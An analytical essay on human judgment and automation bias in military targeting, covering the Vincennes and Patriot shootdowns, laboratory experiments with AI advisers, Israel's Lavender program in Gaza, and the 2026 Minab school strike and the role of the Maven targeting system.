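| Time available | Under four minutes | About one minute | More than four hours |
| Danger the operators saw to themselves | An F-14 attack during a gun battle | A missile heading for the battery | None to the crew in Nevada |
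| What might have corrected it | The height on a console | Waiting, other IFF codes, a wider radar picture | The analysts' reports of children |

Fogarty asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew of the Vincennes had reported things their consoles did not show. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person already convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new evidence to fit it. The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence officers had warned of trouble around the Fourth of July. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the American frigate USS Stark.

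Recent experience also made an airliner seem unlikely. Between 2 June and 2 July, American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A sailor judging by those figures would have put the chance of an airliner at little more than 1%. But the figures understated how common airliners were, because the crews had challenged only the aircraft that worried them. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf region.

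Stress made it harder to notice the mistake. One of the cruiser's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell to the control room floor. Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on others for information about aircraft. Afterwards the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised better displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

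Uruzgan shows that expectation can mislead people even when they are under little stress. The crew in Nevada were in no danger and could watch for hours, but more time helps only if somebody uses it to look for evidence against the first impression. After an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 killed an aid worker, Zemerai Ahmadi, an official review again found that analysts may have been too ready to accept information that fitted what they already believed, according to The Washington Times (2021).

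Agreement among colleagues can make a false impression more convincing. Three other men on the Vincennes supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently. Suppose each of four operators misreads a display one time in ten. If they read it independently, all four will be wrong once in 10,000 times (0.1⁴), but if three of them repeat what the first one said, all four will be wrong one time in ten. The soldiers who shot down White had a similar problem. Several Patriot batteries seemed to confirm that there was a missile, but the analyst John Pike told Riggs that the system was confused because every radar was reporting a separate track.

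The mistaken beliefs also persisted after the attacks. The Pentagon first told the public that Flight 655 had been diving outside its air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts. In Uruzgan, commanders took nearly 12 hours to report the civilian casualties, although the drone's video had shown women and children.

A reluctance to kill innocent people could hardly have prevented most of this, because the operators did not believe they were about to kill any. Rogers thought he was defending his crew, and the Patriot soldiers thought a missile was seconds from hitting them or the troops they protected. All of them would have felt it was right to fire. Uruzgan is a partial exception, because the drone crew and the ground team had heard that two children might be present. A more scrupulous person might have insisted on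 finding out who the two were before anyone attacked.

### The attacks that operators called off

These cases are a biased sample. Investigators studied them because people died, and an operator who correctly holds fire usually leaves nothing to investigate. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, the loss made news around the world even though both aviators ejected safely, as Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. If the crew had recognised the jet in time, few people outside the navy would have heard of the encounter.

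The records of the disasters do include some decisions not to fire. The day before the Vincennes fired, the crew of USS Halsey warned off an Iranian F-14 that looked threatening, without shooting at it. The 150 challenges of the previous month also seem to have ended peacefully, but a challenge is only a question put to a pilot, and crews may never have come close to attacking most of those aircraft.

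The Patriot batteries provide better evidence, because there the computer was in effect proposing attacks. Before the war, Riggs saw an employee of the manufacturer burst into a command post shouting at the soldiers not to shoot, and they told him they had nearly brought down a navy F-18. On the night White died, the screens of another battery showed his flight leader's jet as a missile too. That battery was about 100 miles further back and had more time. Its officers had orders to launch, but they waited to look at the flight data, and the pilot lived. The next day, fifteen missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had killed White. It had lost contact with its command post and had the authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. According to Riggs's sources, the soldiers believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

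If all of those tracks were friendly, the soldiers stopped 16 of 17 wrongful attacks over the two days, or 94%. A battery that fired at everything its computer called a missile would have attacked all 17. The figure is uncertain because it comes from one news investigation with anonymous sources, nobody could check it since the battalion's data recorders were broken, and it leaves out the Tornado and any other false alarms that Riggs did not hear about. The soldiers also held back because they doubted the computer, with good reason, after one of its labels had led them to kill a pilot. Designers could have built some of that caution into the software by having it compare a target's speed with a missile's before launch.

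Doubt can also be dangerous. The battery with fifteen missiles on its screen had gone into Iraq to protect an American airborne division's desert base. If one of those missiles had been real, soldiers there could have died because the crew was cautious.

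## Experiments on people advised by AI about whom to attack

The Patriot crew that shot down a friendly jet had less time to decide than the crew that waited, so comparing them cannot show how much the computer's label itself mattered. Experimenters can give hundreds of people the same picture, vary only the advice, and make some of it wrong.

These experiments look for two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which includes following wrong advice and failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. A person who follows a machine that is right 95% of the time will usually do well, so accepting advice is not in itself a mistake. To show bias, an experiment has to compare how much people relied on the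 advice with how good it was.

### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 students in a laboratory and 423 Americans online to play a drone operator who had to kill enemies and spare civilians. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

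The robot told participants that it could process such images but might be wrong. In fact it processed nothing, and it disagreed with them in half the rounds whether or not they were right. The researchers showed participants pictures of children and of damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. They also said that any enemy who escaped would kill civilians, so participants could not protect the innocent by never firing.

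| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed identification after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot disagreed with the online participants, their final answers were less accurate than chance. Their first answers were right about two-thirds of the time, so the robot was usually wrong when it contradicted them.

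The robot's appearance made little difference. Students deferred about as often to a life-sized humanoid in the room as to a projection of it. Online, participants changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid, 68.9% with a talking box and 65.1% with a box that only displayed text. An ordinary console would probably influence people about as much.

Uncertainty mattered more. In the laboratory, students who stuck to their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who switched. Those who switched were no surer afterward. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Switching is a sensible choice for someone who is close to guessing and falsely believes the robot is better.

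Holbrook and colleagues think participants should have been more suspicious of a robot that admitted it could be wrong and then disagreed with them half the time. That asks a lot of participants, because a perfect robot would have disagreed only when they were wrong, in about four of the 12 rounds, and this one disagreed in six. Few people would notice the difference, and nobody told them after each round who had been right.

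### Whether reluctance to kill resisted the advice

Participants who first thought they saw civilians were less likely to change their minds when the AI disagreed than those who first thought they saw enemies. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. The result is some of the best experimental evidence that people can maintain moral restraint against a machine's advice, because participants knew that letting an enemy go would also lead to deaths.

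The paper gives coefficients but no separate percentages for switching to and away from firing. If read as log-odds, the coefficients imply that the odds of reversing the decision about firing were roughly twice as high after a first answer of "enemy". If the first answers were evenly split, the 61.9% reversal rate in the laboratory would mean that about 71% of people who first saw enemies reversed their decision, compared with 53% of those who first saw civilians. So the reluctance helped, but the robot still persuaded about half of the second group to fire at people they had taken for civilians.

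If people change their minds more readily when the advice is to hold fire, software that flags possible civilians may add restraint by preventing attacks that the operator would have carried out. But it would also persuade operators to let real enemies go when it mistook them for civilians.

### Machine advisers compared with human ones

The robot experiments had no human adviser, so they cannot show whether people trusted a machine too much or would have deferred to anyone. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared AI and human advice in a study of 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as wing shape. They then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could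 change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested, and randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

When the adviser was supposedly well tested, people changed their answers most often after advice from the human. They changed them more often for the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing, perhaps because they expected even unfinished software to do better than a half-trained person.

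Overall, participants changed their answer in 23% of the 80,158 rounds in which they received advice. This rate includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them and they had no reason to change, so it can't be compared directly with the much higher rates in the robot experiments. If the advice was right half the time, it contradicted participants in half the rounds, however good they were at the task, and they changed their answer in up to 46% of those rounds.

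Bias explains only part of this switching. The participants got an average of 2.65 of five practice rounds right, or 53%, with no time limit and only two possible answers. That is close to guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI deferred to it more than those who knew the least or the most. On an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, the predicted chance of changing an answer on an algorithm's advice was 20% for people at the bottom, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They suggest that beginners know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits. The survey only measured what people already knew, so it does not show that teaching them more would have the same effect.

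### West Point cadets and comparable civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The paper reports several pairs of figures with different denominators, so they are easy to confuse.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians | Share of what |
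|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, raw rate | 14% | 23% | All rounds with advice |
| Changed their answer, main comparison | 6.5% | 11.6% | Not stated |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% | Apparently all easier rounds with AI advice |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds in which the AI advice was wrong |

The simplest rates are the raw ones, which are the number of changed answers divided by the number of rounds with advice (2,072 for cadets and 6,254 for civilians). The rates in the main comparison are about half as high, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain what they divided by. Cadets changed their answers less often than civilians, by about two-fifths in the raw rates and by nearly half in the main comparison.

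The adjusted estimate is the most useful for judging automation bias because it covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong and participants could have checked its answer against the picture. Cadets followed the bad advice less than half as often as civilians.

The paper's figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues report that 44% of cadets' responses and 45% of civilians' showed it, and conclude that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. But they seem to have counted everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, including people who had been right from the start. The civilian total of 1,592 rounds roughly matches the expected number of easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45%), which suggests it includes all of them. About half of those rounds had correct advice, so the 718 supposed rejections would be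 about 90% of that half. Most of these people probably agreed with the adviser. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was a machine. In the main comparison, they changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. They changed them 6.5% of the time for an algorithm and 6.1% for a human. Neither distinction significantly affected how often the civilians changed theirs.

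Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is reasonable, but the description in this experiment was no guide to the accuracy of the advice, which the researchers varied at random under both descriptions. Cadets nearly doubled their rate of switching because of one sentence. In a war, that sentence may come from the system's manufacturer or the officers who bought it.

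It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They got 77% of practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, but the gap in following bad advice remained after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. Military education may explain the gap, but background in AI did not predict the errors in that analysis, which weakens the idea that lessons about AI were the reason. The groups also differed in nationality, and the surveys were three years apart, during which many more people began to use AI. Only an experiment that trained some cadets and not others could isolate the effect of training.

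### Cadets who shot people holding cameras

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues found no clear effect of AI labels on cadets' decisions about whether to fire. The cadets watched videos in the role of a gunner operating a remote weapon to protect soldiers on patrol. A stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera. The cadets had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some videos had text labels like those of real image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Wrong labels had no significant effect on the decisions of 54 cadets who watched clear footage or of 27 others who watched darker, blurred footage.

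People may ignore a label when they are confident in what they see. That would fit the robot experiments, in which the least confident participants deferred most. But the second group was so small that the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect in blurred footage, where labels should matter most.

The cadets did not show much restraint without the machine's help either. In one set of clips, the stranger sometimes held an oddly shaped camera. The statistical model estimates that if this person wore military clothing and the label was wrong, 68% of cadets would shoot in clear footage and 80% in blurred footage.

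The cadets studied by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues may have shot too readily, although the paper suggests that they hesitated to pull the trigger. It reports that with clear footage, decisions were right 96.1% of the time for withholding fire and 68.9% for shooting. These figures make more sense as the share of each kind of decision that turned out to be right. Given the overall accuracy of 77.6%, cadets would then have fired in about 68% of the clips, although only about half showed an armed person. If so, they probably mistook the camera for a weapon.

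### Advice about what is right

All these tasks had a correct answer. Advice could also influence an operator who knows the facts and has to decide whether an attack would be wrong.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in a simulated command centre. The cadets then chose among five options in an imaginary war, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to doing the reverse. Sacrificing all the civilians led to the fewest deaths, four million instead of six million. After each cadet's first choice, the assistant recommended minimising total deaths.

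Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice, 20 of the 41 advised by the robot and 10 of the 21 advised by the human. These shares are almost identical, but with groups this small, a sizeable difference could go undetected. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 changed their choice again, 16 of them back to their original choice.

A written recommendation from a familiar adviser persuaded many future officers to accept more civilian deaths, at least in a hypothetical scenario. They may have been weighing the reason rather than deferring blindly, since the prospect of saving two million lives could change a thoughtful person's mind. Some cadets might also have changed their answer just because the researchers asked again, and the experiment had no group without an adviser to test this. But their second change suggests that many had no firm view to begin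 with.

Automation might also weaken restraint by making operators feel less responsible. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, cite a 2012 flight simulation in which people felt less control over what happened as automation increased. To look for the same effect in decisions to kill, they designed a task in which 31 Belgian cadets played drone operators. Attacking an enemy could also kill nearby allies, and the system either gave no help, provided information or made a recommendation. They predicted that cadets would attack more often and feel less responsible the more help the system gave, but their main aim was to test the method.

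### What the tasks leave out

Participants in these experiments knew that their decisions could not kill anyone, and the aircraft task did not ask them whether to fire. Real operators might check more carefully because lives depend on it, or less carefully because, unlike the participants, they are tired and have a commander waiting for an answer. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble the way armed forces identify targets.

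The advice was also far worse than any army would tolerate, since the robot's advice was random and the aircraft advisers were wrong in about half the rounds. But people may not do better with a more reliable system. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

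A numerical example helps to explain why. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong, and its operator, like the students in the laboratory, independently classifies 72% of targets correctly.

| | Wrong proposals | Correct proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 20 | 980 |
| Operator disagrees | 14 | 274 |
| Operator agrees | 6 | 706 |

If the operator objected at every disagreement, they would stop 14 of the 20 wrongful attacks, a stopping rate of 70%. But only about 5% of their objections would be right. An operator who learned this from experience would have good reason to give up objecting, and if they did, the stopping rate would fall towards zero. The operator can avoid this only by being much more accurate than the students were, or by having information the system lacks.

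### Measures against over-trust

A common proposal is to make operators record their own judgment before they see the machine's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people agreed with an AI more often if they saw its answer before forming their own. This precaution is not enough by itself. Participants in the robot and aircraft experiments always answered first, and most of those who faced the robot still deferred to it when it disagreed. None of these experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much worse that would have been. Recording a first answer also lets supervisors see how often operators abandon their own judgment and whether they do so to attack or to hold fire.

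Designers can also slow the operator down, for example by requiring them to think for a set time before seeing the recommendation, or by showing it only on request. Holbrook and colleagues describe an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-trust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. It is uncertain whether they would work for choosing targets, where an enemy might escape during the delay.

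According to a 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs make people check the machine's output independently, while the machine's explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. In targeting, an operator would need the original video or another source to check against, because a summary by the same software could repeat its mistake.

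Long shifts call for other precautions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising automation gradually wears down the attention and skill it requires. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely. The researchers propose rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue, building in pauses, and having them practise the underlying work to keep their skills. They base these proposals on research into other kinds of work. A task of 10 or 12 rounds is too short to test them, because the problem develops over hours or months.

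Armed forces could also try to select or train better operators. The West Point results are encouraging, but the cadets still followed some advice they could have recognized as wrong. The survey of 9,000 people suggests that a short introduction to AI could even make operators trust it more.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, write that researchers do not yet understand under what conditions human oversight works. They warn that supervisors can add errors, and that a badly designed system can make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. An operator who has ten seconds and no independent view of the target is in roughly that position, even if they record an answer first.

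## Approving targets proposed with software: Gaza from 2023 and Minab in 2026

In Gaza from October 2023 and in Iran in 2026, the Israeli and American armed forces used software to help choose targets, and people formally approved the attacks. Thousands of civilians died in Gaza, and an American strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people. One explanation is that the approvers trusted the software and stopped judging for themselves, as people often did in laboratory experiments. Another is that commanders had already decided how much checking to allow and how many civilian deaths to accept.

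### Six officers' account of Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a program called Lavender that rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected fighters, most of them junior. A second program alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, and the air force often bombed him there.

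According to the officers, staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. About two weeks into the war, commanders let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on a target and having "zero added value as a human", except as a stamp of approval. The main check was that the target was a man, because the officers assumed the armed groups had no women fighters.

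At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. But more time alone would not have helped much. The officers said Lavender wrongly marked police and civil defence workers, fighters' relatives, men who shared a fighter's name, and people using a phone that a fighter had once owned. An officer who checked only for a man's voice would catch the mistake if the phone had passed to the fighter's sister, but if it had passed to his brother, the officer could listen for an hour and still approve the attack.

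The error rate of 10% is also rough. If the sample contained 300 names, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 13%, or about 2,500 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000. The list grew or shrank as commanders changed the score at which somebody counted as a fighter, and an error rate measured at one score may not hold at another. The air force did not attack everyone on the list, so these figures do not estimate how many people were killed by mistake.

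One officer told The Guardian that everyone in the unit had lost people in Hamas's attack of 7 October. The officer trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier. "The machine did it coldly," the officer said. "And that made it easier." The software may have spared some people whom an angry soldier would have picked. But if it made killing easier, it also weakened the reluctance to kill that the case for a human operator depends on.

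### What the Israeli military denied

The military told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it had approved for attack. It denied using any AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it was lawful.

The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a talk that a colonel in Israel's signals intelligence unit gave at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. He said his team had started with known members of a group, used machine learning to find people who resembled them, and ranked the results. He said the unit had used this tool in the fighting of May 2021, and that people still made the decisions. The talk is good evidence that the military had such a method before the war, but it doesn't show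 how anyone used Lavender after October 2023.

The denial about checking is harder to assess, because the directives may well have required an independent examination while officers under pressure did something much quicker.

| Claim about Gaza | Evidence for it | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Software cross-referenced intelligence on suspected fighters | Unnamed officers and the military itself | Agrees |
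| Software rated people as likely fighters | Unnamed officers, and a colonel's recorded talk about an earlier tool | Denies it |
| Officers spent about 20 seconds on a target | Unnamed officers | Says that its directives required an independent examination |
| About 10% of the names were wrong | Unnamed officers describing an internal check | Has not confirmed the figure |
| Officers could risk 15 to 20 civilian lives to kill a junior fighter | Unnamed officers in two investigations | Acknowledges only that the rules changed after 7 October |

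### How many deaths the rules allowed

The New York Times published the second of those investigations in December 2024. Its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to vet, approve or carry out strikes. They described an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers were only rarely allowed to risk ten or more civilians.

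The reporters also found that the military often used phone activity across a neighbourhood to estimate how many people were in a building. Some strikes came hours after the target was last located. In November 2023 the military halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking fighters. It told the newspaper that its methods had always followed the law.

A limit of about 20 is better supported than the 20-second check because two teams of journalists reported it, although they may have shared some sources. It probably also mattered more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an air force makes 100 strikes on homes, each strike kills the target and four bystanders, and 10 of the targets are civilians whom the software marked by mistake.

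| What changes | Strikes | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 410 |
| Approvers catch every mistaken identity | 90 | 360 |
| Rules make crews wait until only one bystander is at risk | 100 | 110 |

Perfect identity checks would save 50 of the 410 civilians, or 12%. The other 360 would still die in strikes on real fighters that the rules allowed. An officer who thought those deaths wrong would have had to reject correctly identified targets repeatedly, against army policy and during a war, and extra seconds to review each target would not have made that easier.

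### How a school stayed on the American target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during lessons. The local prosecutor's final count, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), is 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Iranian state media gave a toll of 182. In July the Associated Press, in a reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), still could not establish a complete list of the dead or how many missiles had hit the school.

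The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the same compound. Satellite images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A 2018 image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. But in American records, the building was still part of the base. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that military investigators had determined that the United States was responsible, and that outdated targeting data might explain the mistake. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from data that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied.

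An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official database that planners use to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late. A July letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026) notes that reviewers returned to the site several times without updating the entry. The analyst's information reached nobody who could cancel an attack.

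The Minab compound was probably on a list that Central Command had built over decades, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. His sources, mostly unnamed former officials and people familiar with the campaign, said that military lawyers scrutinise such lists and that reviewers recheck the targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer with only the outdated file would have had little reason to doubt it, but could have seen the new walls and entrance by comparing an old satellite image with a recent one. An internet search might also have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings.

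American doctrine also includes an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, called "target vetting". A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command did it. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the laws of war are stricter, requiring an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

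### The warnings that commanders bypassed

In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed software warnings that information on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and had approved strikes that included the one on the school (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of Cohen's sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The alerts were part of the platform on which staff develop targets. According to Common Dreams' account of the same reporting, the alerts indicated that the intelligence needed re-vetting.

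If CNN's sources are right, this was the best opportunity to prevent the attack. The commanders had the authority to stop it and a reason to doubt the target. In their defence, a warning about old intelligence would not have shown that the building was a school. Much of the target list was also old, and an alert attached to hundreds of entries does little to show which one is wrong. But the remedy for every entry was to check it again or leave it off the first day's list. The senators point out in their letter that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

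In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission concluded that the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at, and that the Americans had been reckless in failing to verify what it was. Recklessness means taking a serious and unjustified risk, and does not require anyone to have known that there were children inside. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

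### Fewer people and more targets

The United States had recently employed people to prevent this kind of mistake. The Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm in August 2022 and then hired about 166 people to carry it out (Crootof, 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*). Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in 2025, dismantled most of that work. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, The Intercept (2026) reported.

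Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) attributes these details to a Bloomberg investigation in September. Officials told ProPublica that Trump and his aides had also lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and widened the categories of target.

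American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. This pace need not have limited the checking, because staff could have reviewed fixed sites in the weeks before. Suppose Central Command's civilian-harm team had four 40-hour weeks to review a list of 1,000 targets.

| Size of the team | Hours available | Time for each target |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 1,600 | 96 minutes |
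| One person | 160 | Under 10 minutes |

Ten minutes might be enough to search for a school online, but not to order new satellite images and question the analysts who know a site. The single reviewer would also have had other work, and so less time than calculated. Still, nobody can show that the full team of ten would have caught the mistake, since earlier reviewers had looked at Minab repeatedly and left the entry unchanged.

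### What Maven contributed

The main targeting software in the Iran war was the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources, suggests and ranks targets, and helps staff match weapons to them, reducing hours or days of planning to minutes. Defense One (2026) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude works inside Maven, quickly scanning and summarising documents. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. She also said the speed was eroding people's ability to cross-check, although commanders still made the final decision.

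Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets in Iran and to help choose weapons. Earlier reports said that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of this establishes that Maven suggested the school. Albergotti's sources said in March that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed site that people had chosen long before. The sources blamed the analysts who had compiled and checked the target lists.

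Bloomberg's September account of the Pentagon's internal review added overreliance on AI to the causes, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Erfan's headline overstates this by saying that the Pentagon blames AI. According to Bloomberg, Maven cut the time staff spent on target lists from hours to minutes, and some people at Central Command expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed.

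The March and September accounts are compatible. People put the building on the list and failed to remove it, and other people then relied on software to catch such mistakes. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than human analysts can. That may be true of a system set up to compare satellite images or search public records, but Maven evidently did neither for Minab.

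Bloomberg's account, in which staff waited for a warning that never came, is harder to reconcile with CNN's, in which commanders ignored warnings they received. The alerts may have covered only the age of the intelligence, while Maven failed to detect the conflict between the database entry and the analyst's note. The staff who relied on Maven may also have been different people from the commanders who saw the alerts.

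The Pentagon could clear this up by publishing its investigation. The investigating officer submitted findings to Central Command in April. On 19 May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July an American official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. President Trump, who had first blamed Iran, conceded that month that old intelligence or an American error was "possible", but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

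In September a Pentagon spokesperson said only that the incident remained under investigation. By mid-October, according to Crust News, Hegseth's advisers had told staff that the report would not come out until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not publicly explained the cause, and the claims about ignored warnings and overreliance on AI came from officials whom reporters did not name.

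### Crootof's case against blaming the machine

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argued in April that it hardly mattered whether AI had been involved in the Minab strike. She argued that the Pentagon was using a deeply flawed process for choosing targets and had abandoned the means of improving it. American forces made similar mistakes in Afghanistan with people interpreting the evidence. They killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. Researchers who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification had caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

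She does not consider AI harmless. It can spread bad data faster, add errors of its own and encourage what she calls moral offloading, in which an operator's qualms fade because a machine appears to have made the difficult decision. The Israeli officer who found it easier when the machine chose coldly may be an example. Nor does she think that a human in the loop solves the problem, since that person may defer to the machine. Her remedy is to design the whole process around the weaknesses of both, with enough staff and a serious commitment to avoiding civilian deaths. She adds that this need not cost military success. As special operations missions harmed civilians less often, more of them succeeded. (Better intelligence might have improved both.)

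She wrongly cites the Vincennes disaster as an example of automation bias. The crew, not the Aegis system, labelled the airliner as a fighter. This error weakens her evidence that people defer to machines, but the case still fits her larger claim that people can make such mistakes without AI.

CNN's report about the bypassed warnings, which appeared three months later, strengthened her case considerably. Commanders who override a request to check their intelligence are judging that the risk is worth taking, rather than deferring to a machine. Bloomberg's report fits her argument less well, because staff who relax because they expect software to raise an alarm show a form of automation bias. But their superiors had chosen the pace of work and the number of staff.

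We can compare the explanations by imagining one cause removed at a time. Without Maven, the false entry for Minab would still have been in the database. Central Command might have attacked fewer places on the first day, and the school might have escaped for that reason, but nobody would have been more likely to recognise it as a school. If staff had used Maven but had been required to re-vet every old entry before a strike, somebody would have had a good chance of seeing the playground.

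In Gaza, removing Lavender would have made a bigger difference. Analysts working by hand could hardly have produced 37,000 names of mostly junior fighters within weeks, so the air force would have had fewer homes to bomb. But the army's rules, not the software, allowed officers to kill up to 20 civilians with each junior fighter. Commanders had also authorised officers to accept names without reading the intelligence, so doing so was not exactly automation bias.

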